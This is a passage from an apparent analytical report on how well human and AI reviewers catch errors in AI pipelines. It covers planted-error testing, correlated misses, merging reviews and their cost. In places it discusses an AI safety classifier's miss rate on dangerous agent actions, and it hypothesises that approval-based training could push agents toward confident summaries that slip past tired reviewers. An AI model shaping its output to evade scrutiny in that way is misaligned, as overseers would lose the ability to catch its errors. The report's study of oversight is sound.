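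The prompts were also about the wrong thing, individual commands rather than plans. Users approved 97% of the commands but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them. Many of those rejections probably reflected preferences rather than errors, but people evidently do read a proposal when it concerns their goals and they see one rather than a hundred.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied slower, more careful review. Their 36 participants each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a *silent defect*, meaning the code passed the tests but broke a less visible requirement. The researchers warned everyone beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions.

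Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This figure is the product *d*·*c* from the review formula, because participants had to both notice a defect and get it fixed, so the detection rate alone may be somewhat higher. The share resolved ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

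Participants who missed a defect usually did not suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated her confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An insurer therefore could not find the bad approvals by asking handlers how sure they felt. Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the difference must have gone into repairing the defect. Asking people how *thoroughly* they had checked also worked better than asking how confident they were, as long as each answer was compared with that person's usual rating.

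### Choosing how hard to check

Weak review does not require bias or fatigue. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a fully rational worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. If she delegates, she chooses an amount of effort *s*, between 0 and 1, to spend on checking. In the paper's worked example she detects an AI error with probability

φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*),

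where α is her checking skill. The first bit of effort finds the obvious errors and each further bit finds fewer. When she detects an error, she redoes the task herself. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the worker with probability *w*, a delegated task ends up right with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*)·φ(*s*)·*w*.

This formula describes one review that detects errors at a rate of φ(*s*), corrects them successfully with probability *w*, and raises no false alarms. The worker weighs that probability against her own effort. Her employer gains more from a right result, loses more from a wrong one, and bears only part of the burden of her effort, so the two can prefer different choices.

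Depending on her skills, the worker's best choice is to work by hand, to delegate without checking, or to delegate and check. She never mixes hand work and delegation, because her payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates and is therefore highest when she delegates either none of it or all of it. A tiny change in skill can move her from one extreme to the other.

In the paper's example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A right result is worth 8 to her and a wrong one is worth -6. If doing the task by hand takes effort she values at 1.2, delegating without a check saves her that effort. But the AI's failure rate is ten percentage points higher, which lowers the expected value of the result by 1.4, so she is 0.2 worse off. She will delegate only if checking has a net benefit of more than 0.2.

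A worker with a checking skill of 0.27 can earn at most 0.197 from checking, so she does the task by hand and is right 75% of the time. With a skill of 0.28 she can earn 0.219, so she delegates, checks with an effort of 0.63 and catches 26% of the AI's errors. Her results are then right 72% of the time, and their value to the employer falls by about 10%. The slightly better checker does worse work because her skill is just high enough to make delegating attractive to her but too low to catch enough of the AI's errors. Her delegated work is worth as much to the employer as her work by hand when her skill reaches about 0.39, and above that level AI makes her more valuable.

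A more reliable AI weakens the incentive to check, because the expected gain from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, 1 − *a*. With the same values, the worker puts some effort into checking an AI that is right 65% of the time if her skill is above 0.15. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, like each step of the claims pipeline, the threshold is 1.08. The worker with a skill of 0.28 would accept all of its output unread, which would be the right choice given what she gains and loses. To an observer this would look like falling vigilance, but rest breaks would not fix it. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for visible checking widens the range of skills at which they check.

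The sharp jump depends on the straight-line payoff. Adding a rising penalty for delegating more makes the transition gradual, though the three kinds of behaviour remain. The paper does not test the model's predictions on real workers, but it shows how to estimate the model's quantities, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician got 44.7% of cases fully right alone, the AI 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%, which implies that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. The gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, so the 9.3% figure illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how often clinicians catch errors.

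### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than they can read them, so they start to approve by habit and to rely on cues such as fluent writing. Because the agent now does the work, they also lose the skill they need to judge it.

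Approvals may create a feedback loop, because developers often use them as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, training may favour agents that produce short, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without careful checking. This effect on training is a hypothesis. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from users' own accounts and from related activities such as writing essays with a chatbot.

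The best reply is that reviewers miss errors because they work in poor conditions, and would catch them with better evidence, training and a lighter load. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise. In its account, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and what she can do about a problem, all of which an organisation can change. Participants in the coding experiment readily noticed defects that made a test fail. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%.

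That is the most encouraging result for human review here, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every participant got the feedback. Participants' confidence hardly changed (4.17 before the feedback, 4.09 after), so they checked better without getting better at judging when they had failed. A lighter load also does not seem to be enough on its own, because Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

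It is also unclear how long renewed attention lasts. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In *Bias in the Loop*, the AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven. Both results suggest that an early mistake by the AI does not keep reviewers alert for long.

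Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools help, and they recommend much of what the reply calls for. They want people to practise the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs, because no interface can prevent fatigue after hours of approvals. The two sides disagree less about remedies than about whether organisations will pay for them and whether the gains will last. The experiments support the reply in showing that detection can clearly improve. But for errors that nothing flags, detection never reached 80% in any of them, and the best group, advanced programmers, reached 57%.

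One proposed remedy, which is easy to try immediately, is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled posts before seeing the AI's labels. After seeing them, participants changed only about 16% of their decisions, and their final labels still differed from the AI's in about half of cases. The study had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it can't show whether participants were right to keep theirs. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers the AI's label but makes them choose one from the full list, because an approve button encourages automation bias.

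In the claims pipeline, a handler could type in the invoice total before the screen shows the extracted one. If she entered $2,400 and the extracted total was $4,200, a fixed test comparing the two would reveal the error even if no one suspected it.

### What AI reviewers catch

Boredom does not affect AI reviewers, and the Claude Code classifier blocked the same share of commands however long the session had run. But their detection rates vary at least as much as people's, depending on the model and the kind of error. In the previous section, Llama-3.1-8B recognised 4% of wrong olympiad solutions, while the reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected 171 of 172 planted cheats.

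The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on how many false alarms the builder will accept. Anthropic's classifier has two stages. The first is fast and errs towards blocking. It missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage is slower and re-examines whatever the first one flags. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The test set contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

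Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most alarms can be false. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six alarms would be false. This is tolerable in Claude Code because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed. A claims handler who had to review each alarm would soon learn that most are false.

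Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the opposite worry, that a reviewer will throw away something valuable. They consider AI systems that produce many candidate proofs, few of them valid, for experts who have little time. An AI verifier filters the candidates first. The aim is to set a strict limit on the false-alarm rate *f*, such as 5%, and then get the highest detection rate *d* within it. If a share *p* of the candidates is valid, the number an expert has to read for each valid one is

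1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *f*)].

This is the reciprocal of the share of accepted outputs that are right, which Bayes' rule gave for retries.

The OSVerify method splits verification between two models. The first searches the whole proof, then smaller and smaller pieces of it, and proposes many possible errors. The second judges separately whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Judging a specific proposed error turns out to be easier than judging an entire proof. The table gives detection rates for the open model gpt-oss-120b with false alarms held to 5%.

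| Verifier | Putnam competition problems | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement per proof | 0% | 0% |
| Vote over repeated judgements | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second model | 90% | 62% |

A single judgement can find errors, but it scored zero here because it raised false alarms on more than 5% of valid proofs and had no threshold to adjust. The only way to stay within the limit was to pass every proof. Voting provides a threshold, but extra votes soon stop helping.

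If one candidate in ten is valid, an expert with no filter reads ten for each valid one. With the Putnam figures, voting reduces that to 6.8, OSVerify to 3.8 and the trained version to 2.0. Nie and colleagues found that, averaged over their benchmarks, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, and 57% fewer with training. They used weak models to imitate problems at the edge of a verifier's ability, so stronger models should do better. The 5% limit on false alarms held on the test problems themselves. In use, a builder would have to set the threshold on earlier cases, and the false-alarm rate on new ones could be higher.

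Production-like runs seldom provide such clear figures. The independent reviewer in *Argus* accepted solutions to 388 of 466 tasks at first review, sent back 43 and declared the other 35 tasks blocked. These counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody reported how many of the 388 accepted solutions were wrong.

The figures do set bounds on the reviewer's detection rate. Of the roughly 160 tasks that failed the official tests, the reviewer had sent back only nine, because the other 34 it sent back passed after revision, and it had blocked at most 35. The system therefore accepted at least 115 or so wrong solutions at the first attempt, well above the minimum of 80 from the rougher calculation earlier. The independent reviewer missed none of these if they all came from the 265 tasks that agents reviewed themselves, but if they all came from its own tasks, it caught 78 of about 193 errors,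 or 40%. Its detection rate is therefore between 40% and 100%, assuming every objection it raised was justified. Comparing its tasks with the self-reviewed ones would not show where in that range the rate falls, because the system sent it the harder work.

Agents with no assigned reviewer seem to notice fewer errors. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, though this sample leaves out runs that succeeded because an error was corrected.

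### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

To measure its own detection rate, an insurer needs outputs whose correctness it already knows, and ordinary records rarely provide them. The people who create the reference answers may have seen the AI's output. Schroeder and colleagues found that a model scored higher when graded against labels people had made with AI suggestions. Even without that problem, the choice of reference affects the result. Seeing the AI's output corrected 184 decisions and made 59 correct ones wrong, a ratio of about three to one, when judged by the medical image dataset's original labels. The ratio was three to two when judged by the radiologists' independent standard on a smaller set of images.

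Agreement between two reviewers is a poor substitute for known answers, because two reviewers who pass everything would agree perfectly. In Jarmak's example of 100 outputs, two graders both pass 85, both fail 5 and disagree about 10. They agree on 90% of the outputs, but each passes half of those the other fails.

Alternatively, someone can plant errors by taking claims with verified correct outputs, changing a few outputs in a known way (a misread total, the wrong policy clause, the plumber's account number) and mixing the claims into the reviewer's normal work without telling her which ones were changed. The share of planted errors she rejects estimates *d*, and the share of correct outputs she rejects or changes estimates *f*. A record of what she does after each rejection gives *c*, the chance that a needed correction works, and *h*, the chance that a needless one does harm.

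Planting errors also makes it easier to collect enough of them to measure a reviewer's detection rate. Jarmak describes a stream of 1,000 outputs with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two, so a single miss would move the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Measuring a true rate of 80% to within ten points takes about 60 errors. At the running example's error rate of 5%, that means checking about 1,200 ordinary outputs by hand, or planting 60 errors. Smaller tests leave wide margins of error. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 56% to 94%. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI reviewer found a material problem in 8 of 20 pieces of work, and the 95% interval ran from 19% to 64%.

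The planted errors have to resemble real ones in kind and difficulty. Suppose a handler catches 36 of 40 misread totals and 20 of 40 wrong clauses. The simple average is 70%. But if four fifths of the pipeline's real errors are wrong clauses, her detection rate in practice is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%. Past errors that customers or auditors discovered are a good source of planted errors, though they leave out the kind that nobody finds.

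If one claim in five contains a planted error, the handler will see errors far more often than usual and probably look harder, so the test will overstate her normal detection rate. Spreading 60 planted errors over several months keeps the frequency realistic and shows whether her detection rate falls during a shift or over the year. The system also has to remove each planted claim before the payment step, whether or not she catches the error.

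AI reviewers can take the same planted-error test faster and more often, and they need a new one whenever the builder changes the model or its instructions. Testing people raises a further problem because it also monitors employees. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using planted errors to signal when someone needs a break, a rotation or retraining, but they warn that managers may use the results to judge performance instead. If handlers know that their pay depends on catching planted claims, they will learn to recognize them, and the measured catch rate will rise while real errors keep getting through.

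## Independent checks and what merging reviews loses

A reviewer who detects 80% of errors misses one in five. A second reviewer with the same detection rate helps only to the extent that she catches errors the first one missed. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both reviewers (0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

Two checks are *independent* if the chance that one misses an error is the same whether or not the other has missed it. If each misses a share *m* of errors, independent checks both miss *m*². When misses tend to coincide, they have a correlation ρ above zero, and the share of errors that both checks miss is

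*m*² + ρ·*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 triples the share of errors that both reviewers miss, from 4% to 12%. Dividing the formula by *m* gives the chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed, which is ρ + (1 − ρ)·*m*, or 60%. She catches 80% of all errors but only 40% of those her colleague missed. An independent reviewer who caught only 40% of all errors would be equally useful as a second check, so having different blind spots from the first reviewer can make up for being less skilled.

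Nuclear engineers have used the same equation for human error since 1983, in THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which sorts pairs of actions into five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that each level corresponds to a fixed value of ρ. The table applies those values to the claims pipeline, with two reviews after every step.

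| Dependence level | ρ | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss | Runs left with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Low | 0.05 | 24% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 31% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| High | 0.5 | 60% | 12% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 4.9% |

The last row is also the result with only one review per step. The levels are a convention. THERP's handbook gave no documented basis for the values and recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates, from students operating a reactor simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the eight exclude pairs that never failed together, so the estimates probably overstate the usual dependence.

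### Why separate reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even without conferring. *N-version programming*, a method some engineers of safety-critical software used in the 1980s, helps explain why. They had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side, so that a majority vote would hide a fault in any one of them. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

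Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that they will not do so if some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

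The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so that is the only case in which failures are independent on average.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose every reviewer catches two thirds of the errors in the claims pipeline, but the remaining third are subtle and each reviewer misses 60% of them. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all errors. Two reviewers working separately both miss 12% (⅓ × 0.6²), the same as if ρ were 0.5. A third reviewer would reduce this to 7.2%, compared with 0.8% for three independent checks. If no reviewer can detect some errors, such as a well-forged invoice, adding more reviewers of the same kind will not catch them.

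Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs in their example are harder than others, it would take seventeen versions to reach that rate.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and 23 of them then passed more than 99.9% of a million random tests. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those tests, about ten times as many as if the failures had been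 independent.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Such overlaps occurred even between programmers from different universities. Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to their objections. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not hold for other programs. They did not conclude that redundancy is useless, only that it may improve reliability less than a calculation assuming independent failures would predict.

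Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, using a range of models and three programming languages, produced 48 acceptable programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

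A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 tests. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program.

### Common causes and shared assumptions

Reliability engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several safeguards. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The simplest model, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together, and that the rest are independent. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and half of those misses come from a common cause such as a badly scanned invoice, about 11% of errors get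 past both reviewers.

Experience with nuclear plants suggests that this overlap is too large to ignore. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that increased potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk when a plant performs poorly. But the NRC also warns, in another document, that modelling uncertainties can lead to overestimates that affect decisions. An insurer that assumed complete dependence would make a similar mistake, because it would see no value in any second review.

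*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a guide to a later nuclear method, attributes dependence between human actions mainly to a mistaken understanding that persists from one action to the next. A slip, in which someone who understands the situation does the wrong thing by accident, does not make the next error more likely. If a handler overlooks a digit through inattention, we learn little about what her colleague will overlook. But if she wrongly believes that the policy covers slow leaks, a colleague with the same training may well believe it too.

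Using a different crew does not guarantee independence, because both crews can pick up the same mistaken idea from their organisation's culture. According to Whaley and Kelly, new information breaks dependence most reliably, as long as it changes how people understand the situation. In the claims pipeline, phoning the plumber may therefore add more than having a second handler read the same file.

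Training can make reviewers less independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Similarly, if an insurer trains both reviewers on the same list of past errors, each will catch more errors, but both may miss the same ones. Showing the second reviewer the first's "approved" probably also increases this overlap, because it anchors the second reviewer's judgment.

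### Shared errors among language models

Different AI models' errors overlap considerably, so using two models does not provide two fully independent checks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure rose to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where a second check would be most valuable.

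In the same experiment, the average program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. A majority vote among three programs raised that to 90%, only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 27% of the possible improvement, and with five programs from one model it achieved 24%. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, even when they asked for an unconventional solution. The experiment tested writing programs rather than reviewing them, but it gives little reason to expect that telling a model to be "strict" in a second review will make that review independent of the first.

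However, groups of five programs from the same model passed every test 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because stronger models supplied more of the programs that survived an initial screening, so more of the same-model groups consisted of good programs. Replacing a good reviewer with a weak one for variety can make the result worse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a different kind of overlap: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.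 Test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so some agreement beyond chance would be normal even for models with nothing in common.

The 60% leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ. It matters most where a system compares two answers, because an error gets through only if both answers contain the same one. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Similarly, if one model misreads the invoice total as $4,200 and another misreads it as $2,900, the disagreement stops the claim.

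A judge model that works out its own answer fails in the same way. When Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers to score other models, the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. An insurer choosing an AI reviewer should therefore measure how often it catches errors made by the model it will review.

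Some very high correlations in this literature concern forecasting errors rather than mistakes missed in review. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from the event. The comparison with people suggests that the models' judgments are unusually similar, but the figures don't show how often two AI reviewers would overlook the same misread invoice.

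A different method can still find mistakes that strong models miss. Nie and colleagues ran their verifier on 11 research papers from OpenAI and found mistakes in every paper that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. The verifier used both a different procedure and a different model, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

An insurer can estimate ρ for its own two reviewers by giving both the same planted errors. Suppose there are 60 errors and each reviewer misses 12. If the reviewers were independent, they would both miss two or three of the 60. If they both miss seven, the second reviewer has missed 58% of the errors that got past the first, and solving for ρ gives about 0.48. With only 12 misses per reviewer, the uncertainty is roughly 0.35 in either direction, but even the low end of that range is above zero, so the reviewers are probably not independent.

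### Replacing two reviews of the same output with one

People use "merging" for several changes that have different effects. The simplest is to remove one of two reviews of the same output, which takes away the second chance to catch an error. The share of errors that escape rises by

*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ρ).

With *m* at 0.2, merging the two reviews lets through an additional 16% of errors if the reviews were independent, 8% if ρ was 0.5, and none if both reviewers missed exactly the same errors. For the whole claims pipeline, merging raises the share of wrong runs to 4.9%, from 1.0% with independent reviews or 3.0% with ρ at 0.5.

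Giving the remaining reviewer both checklists and more time might avoid this loss, but that reviewer would have to catch 96% of errors to match two independent reviewers, or 88% to match two with a correlation of 0.5. The 88% target may be realistic if the checklists cover different things, such as the arithmetic and the wording of the policy. If they cover the same things, each item is checked once instead of twice.

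### Replacing step reviews with one end review

Replacing the five step reviews with one end review does not necessarily reduce the success probability. If the end reviewer catches each error with the same 80% probability, an error from any given step remains in 1% of claims (0.05 × 0.2) and about 95% of claims (0.99⁵) end up correct, the same as with five step reviews.

Keeping the detection rate at 80% is difficult because the end reviewer has five outputs to check. If she still has only four minutes, she can spend 48 seconds on each. If her detection rate drops to 50%, an error from any given step remains in 2.5% of claims, and the success probability falls to 88% (0.975⁵). Each ten-point drop in her detection rate lowers the success probability by a little over two percentage points.

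The 50% is an illustration. Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewing only the whole misses errors. The verifier that Nie and colleagues built also reads proofs in parts, and it did better than repeated judgements of complete proofs, though its second model may account for some of the gain.

Merging reviews can reduce the chance of catching early errors by more than these figures suggest. The 95% for step reviews assumes that each reviewer checks only one step. If each reviewer also has the invoice and rechecks all the work up to that point, they have five chances to catch a total misread early on, but only one to catch a wrong account number in the last step. The table compares the arrangements.

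| Review arrangement | Success probability |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| One end review, catches 50% of errors | 88% |
| One end review, catches 80% of errors | 95% |
| Review after each step, covering that step only | 95% |
| Review after each step, rechecking all earlier steps, a third of errors subtle | 98% |
| Review after each step, rechecking all earlier steps, all reviews independent | 99% |

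The row with subtle errors uses the earlier example, in which everyone catches the obvious errors and each reviewer misses 60% of the subtle ones. Replacing those reviews with a single end review raises the share of wrong claims from about 2% to 5%, even if the end reviewer still catches 80% of errors. But rechecking takes time, and the later reviewers must look at the source documents.

### Giving several reviews to the same reviewer

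A company can also keep every review but have one person or model do them all. This may weaken the pipeline, depending on whether the reviews are meant to catch the same error.

If the same reviewer does both checks, her blind spots weaken the second one. A handler who misunderstands the deductible when she reviews the calculation will misunderstand it again when she reviews the payment order, so her second review adds little. She has a better chance of catching a slip, because she may notice in the afternoon a digit she skipped in the morning. A model, however, is likely to repeat its mistake, as with the smudged invoice.

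If each review covers a different step, shared blind spots have almost no effect on the probability of success. Suppose the review of the first step has to catch a misread invoice, and the review of the fifth has to catch a wrong account number. Neither review could have caught the other's error, so having one person do both doesn't remove a second chance to catch either error.

Suppose the same handler does all five reviews. On half of her days she catches everything, and on the other half she is tired and misses 40% of errors. Her misses are strongly related, but she still misses 20% on average. On good days every claim ends up correct, and on bad days 90.4% do (0.98⁵). The average is 95.2%, slightly better than the 95.1% from five reviewers whose misses are unrelated. This is because clustered misses are more likely to leave two errors in the same claim, which counts as only one failure.

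But the insurer may still care that the mistakes cluster. On the bad days nearly one claim in ten is decided wrongly, and if the cause is a misunderstanding rather than tiredness, every customer with the same kind of claim may get the same wrong decision. An insurer that could cope with scattered mistakes might not cope with hundreds of identical ones, and the average success probability doesn't show the difference.

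### The case for merging

The main argument for merging reviews is that a single reviewer can notice mismatches between steps. Suppose the extraction step correctly records that a pipe had been dripping for months, and the next step chooses the clause on sudden water damage. Each output looks reasonable on its own, so only someone who reads both will notice the contradiction.

If one error in five cannot be caught by reviewers who each see a single output, and they detect 80% of the rest, they catch 64% of all errors. The pipeline's success probability is then 91% instead of 95%. A single end reviewer who catches 64% of errors would do as well. Merging has no advantage in this calculation if the step reviewers can also read the earlier outputs, so part of its advantage comes from giving reviewers more information rather than from having fewer of them.

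*Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a working method built around such a reviewer. One stage designs a document and another writes it. An auditor then receives both the design and the document, checks every number against its source, and sends each fault back to the stage responsible. People accepted the first version in 55% of interactions with the full method and 32% without it. All the data came from one operator, with no controlled comparison, and the method also gave the AI much better background material, so the auditor's contribution is unknown.

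Merging reviews also reduces false alarms. If two independent reviewers each reject 10% of correct outputs and either can block an output, together they block 19% of the correct ones. Merging also makes one person responsible. With five separate approvals, each handler can truthfully say her own step was fine, but nobody has approved the claim as a whole.

Clear responsibility may affect how hard people look. Psychologists call the tendency to do less when others share a duty *diffusion of responsibility*. A rational reviewer might do the same. In Huang and colleagues' model of checking effort, the incentive to check is proportional to the error rate. With two independent reviews in a row, the second reviewer receives outputs with an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, so she has a fifth of the incentive. The first reviewer's incentive shrinks just as much if she knows that the second will catch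 four fifths of the errors she misses.

Engineers can lower their standards for the same reason. Knight and Leveson report that some people in the 1980s thought each version of a program could be less reliable because voting among the versions would make up for it. Someone even proposed buying software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

How much reviewers can slacken before a second review stops helping depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. A reviewer who works alone and catches 80% of errors lets 20% through. Two reviewers whose misses are independent also let about 20% through if each one's detection rate falls to 55%. If ρ is 0.5, the benefit is gone once each rate falls to 69%, a drop of only 11 points. An insurer can test whether its handlers slacken this much by planting errors both in weeks when they work alone and in weeks when they know a colleague will check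 the same claims.

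## What review costs in labour, computing and rework

Whether a review is worth having also depends on its price. The cost of handling one claim has three parts:

AI execution + reviewers' time + rework.

In the running example, a four-minute review costs $4. Suppose each AI step costs 2 cents and correcting one output takes the handler two minutes, or $2. Two cents is a high estimate for a short step. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports measured model costs of 0.7 to 1.8 cents for a whole task in a system of cooperating agents built on GPT-5.

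The cost of rework depends on where in the pipeline the reviewer finds the error. The five steps make an average of 0.25 errors per claim, and a reviewer who catches 80% of them finds 0.2. If she reviews after each step, she corrects one output per error at $2 each, which averages $0.40 per claim. If she reviews only at the end, and every later output uses the faulty one, an average error spoils three outputs and costs $6 to correct, which averages $1.20 per claim.

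| Arrangement | AI | Reviewers | Rework | Total per claim | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.10 | – | – | $0.10 | 77% |
| End review, 4 minutes, catches 50% | $0.10 | $4.00 | $0.75 | $4.85 | 88% |
| End review, 4 minutes, catches 80% | $0.10 | $4.00 | $1.20 | $5.30 | 95% |
| End review, 20 minutes, catches 80% | $0.10 | $20.00 | $1.20 | $21.30 | 95% |
| Review after each step | $0.10 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $20.50 | 95% |

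Wages are the largest cost in every arrangement that includes a person. Compared with no review, the four-minute end review costs about $29 for each additional correct claim if it catches 80% of errors, and $44 if it catches 50%. Reviews after every step cost $115. Whether any of these reviews is worth paying for depends on how much a wrong claim costs the insurer.

If the end reviewer needs 20 minutes to examine five outputs properly, an end review costs slightly more than five step reviews, because the labour is the same but the errors have spread further and need more rework. Rework after an end review grows roughly with the square of the pipeline's length, since a longer pipeline makes more errors and each error spoils more outputs. Going from five steps to ten raises it from $1.20 to $4.40 per claim, while rework after step reviews only doubles, to $0.80.

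If step reviewers also question 10% of correct outputs and spend two minutes on each, these false alarms add $0.95 per claim, more than twice the cost of correcting the real errors.

Review labour also limits how much AI can save. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts this with the GDPval paper's figures for a process in which an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. With GPT-5, that process was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster than experts working alone. Even if every output had been right, review time would have limited the speed-up to 3.6 times.

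Better AI may not reduce review labour much, because people tend to overlook rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

### One check for a whole chain

Demirer and colleagues ask which steps a firm should give to AI to minimise its workers' time. A worker can do a step by hand or have the AI do it, spending time *t* per attempt on writing the request and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and she asks again until one does. On average, this takes 1/*q* attempts and *t*/*q* of her time.

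If the firm gives the AI several consecutive steps as a chain, each attempt takes the worker only the last step's checking time, but it succeeds only if every step does. If failures are independent, a chain from step *j* to step *k* takes an expected

*t*ₖ / (*q*ⱼ × … × *q*ₖ).

Checking therefore takes a fixed amount of time per attempt, and a longer chain raises the total checking time only by requiring more attempts. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps, measuring time in arbitrary units.

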